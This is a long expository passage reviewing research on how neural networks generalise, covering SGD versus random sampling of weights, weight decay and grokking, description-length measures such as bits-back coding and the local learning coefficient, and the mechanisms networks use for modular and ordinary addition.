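Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used guess-and-check to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser. They compared the average test accuracy of networks found by guess-and-check with that of networks trained by SGD on the same architecture, and repeated the comparison at different widths and depths. If changing the width or depth affects test accuracy similarly under both methods, the architecture explains the effect, but if accuracy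 changes only under SGD, the optimiser must contribute something.

SGD found better networks than guess-and-check did. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary of the results, extra width helped SGD but not guess-and-check, and extra depth made guess-and-check worse. Peleg and Hein attributed Chiang and colleagues' more favourable findings to how that group initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Peleg and Hein's experiments had two classes and at most 32 training examples, because guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical with more examples. If each guessed network had an independent 50% chance of getting each label right, matching all 32 labels would take about four billion draws on average.

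Yang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with larger training sets. They used methods physicists use to simulate molecules to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the most common test performance among weights that fit the training data well was at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

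Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. Their networks classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and every weight is 1 or −1. The base network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible settings. They used the *Wang–Landau algorithm* to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is, and favours moves towards the rarer ones. It can therefore reach settings with perfect training accuracy that guess-and-check would never find.

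The table gives test accuracies for the base network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among settings with no training errors.

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. A deeper network and a wider one also had much smaller gaps at 600 examples than at 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

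The trend is less clear than the summary suggests. Most of the narrowing came between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the gap for SGD widened in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. Whether the advantage shrinks also depends on how one measures it. On MNIST, the ratio of a typical random solution's test errors to gradient descent's rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent led by at least five points in every comparison.

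The experiment was also small, using only 600 examples, or 1% of the MNIST training set, and one run still took 645 hours. Restricting the weights to 1 and −1 removes much of what distinguishes gradient descent from sampling, because the network can't be rescaled and the overall size of its weights is fixed. The gradient-based runs also kept real-valued copies of the weights and rounded them to 1 or −1 to compute the outputs, so the two methods didn't move through the same space.

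On the evidence so far, the function prior predicts a good deal about which functions training finds. Only one experiment has compared gradient descent with the prior alone across a range of training-set sizes, and gradient descent reliably did better. Nobody has made the same comparison for a large network with ordinary weights.

### Weight decay

Many training methods use a loss that depends on the implementation as well as the function. For example, *weight decay* adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so two implementations of the same function can have different losses.

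In the two-weight model, the penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²), where λ sets its strength. The settings (10, 0.2) and (1.41, 1.41) both compute 2x, but a² + b² is about 100 for the first and 4 for the second, so weight decay gradually moves the weights from the first towards the second. The penalty also affects which function the model learns, because the smallest a² + b² that gives a slope of c is 2|c|, which is larger for steeper slopes. The total loss is lowest at a slope of 2 − λ (if λ is below 2). With λ = 0.1, the model ends up computing 1.9x and no longer fits the example exactly.

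In a larger network, the most efficient implementation may work completely differently from the one training finds first. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* uses this to explain *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but fails on new inputs for a long time before suddenly getting them right. The transformers that learn addition modulo 113 do this. According to the paper, they contain two kinds of circuit (parts that jointly perform a task). One memorises the training pairs, and the other performs the addition.

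Each circuit contributes to the scores for the possible answers. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, so minimising it pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. If the adding circuit is more efficient but forms more slowly, the network memorises first. Later, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the adding circuit and shrinking the memorising one, and its accuracy on new pairs jumps.

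Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional pair, while an adding circuit can handle new pairs with the weights it has. So there should be a critical size at which the two are equally efficient, and below which memorising is more efficient. The researchers tested the premise by training some networks on random answers, which forces them to memorise, and others on enough data that almost all of the score came from the adding circuit. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, but the adding networks didn't.

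The theory also predicted a new effect, which the researchers then observed and called *ungrokking*. A network that has learned to add goes back to memorising if it continues training on only a small part of the data. The network started this further training with the right answer to all 12,769 pairs and saw no new or contradictory examples. When the remaining set was below the critical size, its accuracy on the other pairs still fell almost to zero. The drop was sharp and came at the same size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as expected if only the relative efficiency of the circuits matters.

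Near the critical size, neither circuit should have much of an advantage. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six improved late in training but ended with only middling accuracy on new pairs, such as 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data before reaching perfect accuracy.

These results are evidence against equating small weights with short programs. The one-line program for addition takes 160 bits and a list of just a hundred answers takes about 680, yet weight decay favours memorising whenever the training set is below the critical size, which the researchers estimate at somewhat under 1,500 pairs. Efficiency also varied considerably between random starting points, even among networks that had learned to add. The researchers suspect that many circuits carry out the same algorithm with different efficiency, and that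 the starting weights determine which one the network learns.

The same reasoning may apply to language models. Transformers can answer a question by using information in the prompt or by recalling information stored in their weights. Singh and colleagues found that without weight decay, the ability to use the prompt later gave way to recall, but with weight decay it stayed strong. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* conjectures that using the prompt is the more general method and therefore more efficient given enough data. However, efficiency is harder to define when many circuits each contribute part of an answer.

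Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because networks sometimes grok without it, though usually more slowly. The researchers guess that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits. The starting weights matter too. Kunin and colleagues shortened the delay before grokking in modular arithmetic by changing the relative sizes of the layers' initial weights.

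## How can the complexity of one particular network be measured?

All networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so that number can't measure what a particular network has learned. It also overstates what a network contains. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that engineers can often prune a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance.

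Better measures start from the idea behind flat minima, that a weight takes fewer bits to record if it needn't be precise.

### Coding the weights with a tolerance

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who knows a set of inputs and their correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its errors. The receiver can work out every correct output from these. The best network is the one with the shortest total message.

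If the sender codes every weight to the same fine precision using a fixed Gaussian, minimising the message length is the same as training with weight decay. Hinton and van Camp call the uniform precision "a terrible waste of bits", because some weights can be very imprecise without affecting the predictions much. They therefore replace each weight with a Gaussian that has its own mean and spread. A wide spread should reduce the bits needed to send the weight, but it also makes the network's errors larger, and these then take more bits to send.

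The *bits-back argument* explains why a vague weight takes few bits to send, even though the sender still has to transmit an actual number and, it seems, the spread too.

### Getting bits back

For example, it takes log2(27) ≈ 4.75 bits to name one of the threshold unit's 27 settings. Twelve of these settings compute constant 0, so a sender who wants that function can let part of another message decide which of the twelve to send. This choice can carry log2(12) ≈ 3.58 bits. Once the receiver knows the correct outputs, it can list the same twelve settings, see which one arrived, and recover those 3.58 bits. The sender would have had to transmit them anyway, so describing constant 0 takes a net 4.75 − 3.58 = 1.17 bits, which is −log2 P(f). Only one setting computes AND, so the choice of setting carries no extra bits and describing AND takes the full 4.75.

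Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Chris Wallace with proposing this scheme in 1990. The name comes from Hinton and van Camp, whose version for real-valued weights works as follows:

1. Training produces a distribution Q for a weight. The sender uses random bits to pick a value w from Q, rounded to a very fine precision t.
2. The sender transmits w using a distribution P agreed in advance, which takes −log2(t·P(w)) bits, and then transmits the network's errors.
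3. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, runs the same training algorithm and obtains the same Q.
4. Knowing Q and w, the receiver recovers the −log2(t·Q(w)) random bits that picked w.

The precision t cancels, and the average net cost is

∫ Q(w)·log2(Q(w)/P(w)) dw,

which is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of Q from P. For example, let P have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. With t = 2^(−20), sending the weight takes 21.5 bits on average and the refund is 18.7, so the net cost is 2.8 bits. Making Q ten times narrower adds 3.3 bits. If the data don't constrain the weight at all, Q can equal P and the weight costs nothing. The incoming weights of a dead unit are therefore free.

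With the threshold unit, the recovered bits accounted for every setting that computes the function, so the net code length depended only on the function and the prior. A Gaussian Q covers only the neighbourhood of one setting. It misses equivalent settings elsewhere, such as the roughly 10^188 produced by reordering a hundred tanh units and flipping their signs. Including those would recover up to about 625 more bits. Honkela and Valpola consider it reasonable to leave them out in practice, since a trained network uses only one of the copies.

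### Predicting the data while learning

The sender can also avoid transmitting the weights. In *prequential coding*, sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first few labels with a simple code that treats all labels as equally likely. Both sides then train their networks on those labels identically, including the same random choices. They use the trained network's predictions to code the next block of labels, retrain on all the labels so far, and repeat until every label has been sent. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label takes only 0.15 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if ten labels were equally likely.

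In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compared this method with others on the training labels of two image collections. The table gives the code lengths in thousands of bits. The variational code is Hinton and van Camp's method with modern training.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All labels equally likely, no network | 199 | 166 |
| Weights stored at 32 bits each (errors not included) | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
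| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

Coding the labels by storing the network's weights directly takes far more bits than coding them without a network. The prequential code takes only about 0.07 bits per MNIST label, even though the receiver starts with no trained network. The total length of this code, minus the bits needed to code the same labels with the final network, estimates how much information that network's weights hold about the labels.

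That estimate depends on the data and the whole course of learning, not just the finished weights. Poor predictions early in training permanently lengthen the code. One large network in the CIFAR-10 experiments was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until it had seen 5,000. Two training runs could end at the same weights and still have different prequential code lengths. A network wired by hand has no prequential code length, because it never learned from data.

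The variational code does describe a particular neighbourhood of weights, and it gave the right result on random labels. Networks can fit such labels perfectly, although a counting argument shows that no code can compress them appreciably. When Blier and Ollivier trained on random labels with the variational objective, the information in the weights fell to about zero. But they were surprised that a method designed to minimise code length produced such long codes on real labels. The Gaussian distributions may have been badly optimised, or too simple in shape to match the region of good weights, but Blier and Ollivier did not settle the cause.

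### The local learning coefficient

That region is often far from Gaussian. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* to deal with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Lau and colleagues adapted the theory's central quantity to a single trained network.

Take a setting w* where the loss is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows a power law,

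V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. Naming a region of volume V takes about −log2 V bits, so halving an already small tolerance costs λ more bits. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as w1² + w2² does around (0, 0), then λ is half the number of weights. The settings with loss below ε then form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Directions in which the loss rises more slowly, or not at all, make λ smaller.

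Consider the model y = ab²x with two weights, a and b. Suppose the correct output is always zero and the average of x² is 1, so the mean squared error is a²b⁴. The model computes the zero function whenever a = 0 or b = 0.

- Near (a, b) = (0, 1), b is almost constant and the loss is about a². It stays below ε when a lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
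- Near (1, 0), a is almost constant and the loss is about b⁴. It stays below ε when b lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

With a tolerance of 10^(−8), the strip is 0.0002 wide near (0, 1) and 0.02 wide near (1, 0). Dividing the tolerance by 16 requires two extra bits near (0, 1) and one near (1, 0). Yet both settings compute exactly the same function, with the same K(f) and P(f). The local learning coefficient is therefore a property of the implementation, or more exactly of the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights. It also depends on the data, since the data determine the loss.

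Rescaling the weights does not change the coefficient, so it avoids the problem with measuring flatness by curvature. In the earlier model f(x) = abx, the settings that compute 2x differ greatly in curvature, but they all have λ = 1/2. This is because the good settings form a strip around the curve ab = 2 whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), and rescaling changes only the constant c. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of the weights. In the model ab²x, the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) have different values of λ, so no such change that preserves the loss can take one to the other.

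A low coefficient doesn't imply a short program either. Lau and colleagues, partly in reply to criticism by Skalse, construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸·f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f2(x),

where f1 is the identity and f2 is a random lookup table. If the data come from f1, the best weight is 1 and the loss near it grows like (1 − w)², so λ = 1/2. If they come from f2, the best weight is 0 and the loss grows like w^16, so λ = 1/16. The random table has the lower coefficient because the architecture makes it easy to reach. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, since real weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They suggest that the coefficient might depend less on the architecture in real neural networks, but they offer no proof.

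### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights and let them wander under gradient descent with added noise, while a weak pull keeps them close to the start. If n is the number of training examples, the estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start).

For suitable noise, the average rise in loss is (1/2)(log n)/n when the loss is a², and (1/4)(log n)/n when it is b⁴. The formula therefore gives the two coefficients from the example.

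The method was accurate for networks without activation functions, with up to 100 million weights, which compute only linear functions but have exactly known coefficients. The true coefficient is unknown for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images, even among networks whose training loss was almost zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of AI models, still presents the coefficient as a measure of "effective local complexity".

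### Does it predict how far a network can be compressed?

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to message lengths. In their code, the sender first names a probability distribution that the model can express and then uses it to code n examples. Sender and receiver share a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution in the model is close to one on the list. A distribution gets a shorter name if a larger volume of weights comes close to it. They prove that if the model can express the true distribution and the examples are independent, the message exceeds the ideal length by

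λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term,

where m is the whole number that governs the logarithmic factor in the volume law. The spacing of the list shrinks like 1/n, because n examples can't justify a finer distinction.

With a million examples, the leading term is about 20 bits for an ordinary model with two weights, which has λ = 1, and about 5 bits for the model ab²x with target zero. The λ in this theorem is determined by all the weights that approximate the true distribution, so the smaller value of 1/4 applies wherever training ends. This λ describes the function in that architecture. The experiments in the same paper use the local coefficient of particular trained networks instead.

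A less formal argument links the local coefficient to *quantisation*, which compresses a network by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. If rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, a network with d weights should need about (λ/d)·log2(1/ε) bits per weight. This estimate comes from comparing the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, without checking that the cell fits inside. It might not fit if the region is long and thin.

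Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each copy, the researchers found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. Copies with higher estimated coefficients needed more intervals, and over a large part of each model's training the relation was close to a straight line, with R² of at least 0.98. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.)

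This is weaker evidence than the fit suggests, because both quantities mostly rise during training, and almost anything else that rises steadily would also correlate with them. The researchers show that plotting compressibility against training time gives similar curves. They also tried other forms of compression. Approximating weight matrices by products of smaller ones mostly gave the expected trend, but removing attention heads gave results too irregular for the researchers to attempt a comparison.

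The absolute values are also implausible. The estimated coefficients are in the hundreds, for models with millions or billions of weights. With these coefficients, the formula would require less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per weight at this tolerance, whereas choosing among even three allowed values takes 1.6 bits. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic and sensitive to the settings of the sampling method. They use the estimates to compare copies of the same model, where the errors may largely cancel.

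### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself instead of its rate of shrinkage. They ask how likely a random draw of starting weights is to land near a given trained network and behave almost identically, meaning that the average KL divergence between the two networks' predictions is below a small limit. Unlike a limit on the loss, this excludes a nearby network that does equally well but gives different answers.

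The method picks random directions in weight space and measures how far the weights can move in each before the network's behaviour changes too much. In a space with n dimensions, the volume depends on the nth power of these distances, so a few unusually long directions can account for nearly all of it. Random samples almost always miss these directions, so the estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use information that the optimiser collects during training to sample the flatter directions more often. This raises the estimate, but nobody knows how close it comes to the true volume.

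For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per weight, more than the 32 bits of a standard number format. The estimated volume may be far too small, or training may have moved the weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. Pythia's estimated volume shrank during training, as one would expect if the network was acquiring information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network ended with a smaller volume than a normally trained one. The difference was visible even on training images where the two networks behaved alike, so the measure detected something their answers on those images didn't show. However,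 the poisoned network had the larger volume until about 30,000 steps into training.

Scherlis and Belrose's results are hard to reconcile with the small coefficients that Urdshals and colleagues found. For the 31-million-weight Pythia, the estimated volume grew as a power of the divergence limit, with an exponent of about 15 million, or half the number of weights. Estimates of λ for the same family are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the loss, or from the Gaussian prior, which limits how much flat directions can contribute. Their sampling method may also be a cause. If the divergence grows quadratically in nearly every sampled direction, the method will produce that exponent even when the rare long directions behave differently.

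### A code that approaches the shortest program

All these measures depend on how one codes or samples the weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a code for transformer weights that is nearly as good as the best program. For inputs X and labels Y, the ideal is

min over f of { K(f) − log2 p(Y | X; f) },

the length of the shortest program for a predictor f plus the bits needed to code the labels with its predictions. They prove that some codes for transformers approach this ideal, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data, as the number of layers and the length of the context grow.

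In the simplest construction, most of the weights form an interpreter for a universal machine. The program is stored in a row of extra tokens placed before the input, and the code uses L bits for a program of L bits. More layers allow the program to run for longer, and more tokens give it more memory. This code assigns probability zero to all other settings of the weights, so it is useless for ordinary training. Shaw and colleagues therefore prove the same guarantee for a more flexible code, whose length one can try to minimise by gradient descent. It uses bits-back with mixtures of Gaussians, which encode weights in fewer bits if they cluster around a few values, and it reuses the same weights in every layer.

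The guarantee concerns only the shortest message, and training may not find it. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, where ordinary transformers usually fail on strings longer than those in training. They compared weights that they had constructed by hand with weights trained from a random start:

| Starting weights and objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
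|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random, description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed by hand, description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built network scores much better on the objective, so the failure lies in the search. To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy its input. Training from a random start again produced weights with a far longer description than the hand-built ones. In the hand-built solution, the mixture had several narrow peaks, so each weight could be coded in few bits as one of a few values. During training from a random start, the mixture collapsed into a single peak.

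## What mechanisms do trained networks use for simple functions?

A code length measures how much information a network's weights hold, but not how the network uses it. Researchers have to analyze its internal computations to find that out. The function they have analyzed most thoroughly is addition modulo 113, because they know it exactly and can check every input.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer they trained to add modulo 113 uses trigonometry. A network could also do this addition by storing all the answers, like the circuit with the wired-in addition table. But this transformer was trained on only 30% of the pairs, and storing just those answers would produce a different function, which is wrong on nearly all the other pairs.

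Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. Each number is then an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network uses several such circles. On circle k, moving from one number to the next means turning by the angle w_k = 2πk/113. The calculation has four steps:

1. The first layer turns a into cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a), and does the same for b.
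2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For example, the cosine of the summed angle is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)). This is a weighted sum of the two results from step 2, with cos(w_k·c) and sin(w_k·c) as the weights.
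4. The output layer adds up these values over all the circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If a is 100 and b is 50, then c = 37 makes a + b − c equal to 113. That is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five cosines are 1 and the total is 5 (if the circles have equal weight). One circle alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On circle 14, for example, 45 is next to 37 and scores 0.998. On the other circles 45 is farther from 37, so its total over all five is only 1.4.

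Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, and replacing the scores with that sum lowers the loss on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduces the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improves it. Networks from other training runs use different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces this difference to the random starting weights, which give some frequencies a head start.

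### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and asked whether networks always find it. Step 2 requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention layer can provide. They therefore fixed the attention to give every position the same weight. The network still learned to add, now modulo 59, and they concluded that it used a different method, the Pizza.

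The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 have the same sum, 4, after subtracting 12, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this using absolute values, which are the same for opposite directions. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

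The two methods give answer c these scores on circle k:

Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on the clock face, the midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores zero. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have very small scores. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. With three circles, their Clock network got every pair right.

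Both complete networks give the same answers, but their scores differ, because only the Pizza formula depends on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between fixed and normal. The networks used the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, and the switch between the two was fairly sharp. Wider networks switched at stronger attention. But most networks that added without error fitted neither description. Only 34% of those with one layer, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers on circles. Some of the others used a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to examine in detail.

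### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. The number 113 is prime, so it has no such factors.

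According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version that needs no factors. A unit tuned to one circle responds most strongly to a group of answers that are close together on that circle. On circle 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so a unit might respond to 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53. Units tuned to other circles respond to other groups, and only the correct answer is near the middle of all of them.

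This requires few circles. A theorem in the same paper shows that with four randomly chosen frequencies for modulus 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Twelve frequencies are enough for a modulus of a million. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues also replaced all the hidden units of ordinary feedforward networks with sums of simple waves and kept perfect accuracy.

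An algorithm this abstract leaves many details open. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard method for searching a graph, which one programmer may write with a linked list and another with a queue. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza can be different programs that implement the same abstract algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and looked at all the units for one frequency together, instead of one at a time. In both the Clock network and the Pizza network, the signals entering these units formed the same flat disc, which is the Pizza's pattern. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with fixed and normal attention. Networks that receive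 the two numbers side by side instead of added together had a different pattern, shaped like the surface of a doughnut. Because the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, the researchers count both patterns as one family.

If McCracken and colleagues are right, the contrast Zhong and colleagues drew was largely a difference in degree. The dispute concerns only step 2, since all sides agree that these networks use a few circles and add up the scores. McCracken and colleagues also report that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable first step uses every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113. Adding a layer or a trainable first step cuts this to a handful. They don't know why, and they ask whether such networks learn something that everyone has missed.

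### Two networks that draw the same skull

Mechanisms are easier to compare in networks that generate pictures, because one can see what every unit computes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures, each produced by a small network that takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed their networks' weights and wiring to produce the next 15. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent eventually led to a picture of a skull.

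Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, converted the skull network into standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the colour of every pixel in the original picture. The two pictures look identical, so the networks compute practically the same function on the grid of pixels.

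Each hidden unit also responds to every point of the picture, so one can draw its responses as another picture. In the bred network, these pictures show left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures look like disorderly patchworks, and none is symmetric before the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, while in the trained network, changing any weight only distorts the picture. They call the bred network *unified* and *factored* because it encodes each regularity once and keeps separate features apart. They call the trained network *fractured* and *entangled*.

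Examining single units might miss equally tidy features that the trained network could have spread over many units. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by looking at the main patterns of variation across each layer's units, and by changing all the weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still lost its structure, while the bred network's changed in meaningful ways. This makes a simple hidden arrangement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

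Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They argue that much depends on the wiring. The bred network has few connections, while the trained one could use every connection between neighbouring layers. When they kept the bred wiring but trained new random weights by gradient descent, some units became symmetric. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed one of any two units with nearly the same responses, retraining after each round. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had clearer, more symmetric patterns. Standard pruning methods left the same number of weights but less orderly patterns. The results also depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed between pictures. Gradient descent can thus find tidier mechanisms in a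 suitable architecture, although it never found one as tidy as the bred network's.

The way people searched on Picbreeder may also matter. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that can judge pictures. Their search also led to a skull, which mostly still looked like a skull when single weights changed, but no weight controlled the mouth or the eyes separately. All this evidence comes from a few pictures that people or models had selected as interesting, so it shows that tidy networks exist but not how common they are.

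The difference between the two skull networks doesn't affect the picture, but it matters if training continues. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied the function |x|, written as k·(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with k = 1, so that changing k changes the slope on both sides at once. They repeatedly trained networks on positive inputs only, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one. Hand-built networks that encoded the symmetry in one place stayed much more accurate on negative inputs than networks trained from scratch. Bred picture networks had a similar advantage, although too large a change in the target could still destroy the symmetry.

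### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. A test can show which sums a model gets right, but not that it computes addition in general, because there are infinitely many sums.

Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They take this as evidence that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for office supplies and animals. They may be right, but a model that adds pencils correctly and geese incorrectly is computing a function more complicated than addition, so a complicated mechanism is less surprising. They report that GPT-4 gets the answer right for every kind of object, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it uses one mechanism or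 several.

Models that add correctly may not follow a single general rule. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many units that each apply a rule useful for only some problems. For example, one unit raises the scores of the answers 5, 05 and 005, and they classified it as a signal that the result lies between 4 and 6. The model reaches an answer by adding up the units' contributions.

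In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 and found a similar split between two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the total, using a rule that Kumar and colleagues quote as "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". The other computes the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

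Combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit can give exact answers, although Kumar and colleagues cite this as an example of heuristics in place of a proper algorithm. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, the last digit always determines the sum, so the method computes the same function as schoolbook addition on those inputs. It would fail on larger numbers if the estimate became less precise, whereas carrying digits works for numbers of any length.

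Newer findings suggest more order than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on circles like those for modular addition. Removing the helix from a layer hurt addition about as much as removing the whole layer. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The helix didn't capture everything the models use for other numerical tasks.

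Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for several kinds of addition. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the model uses the same base-ten circuit for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, such as finding the month six months after August. The paper argues that this is a reason to trust the model on new examples, as long as the circuit still controls the output.

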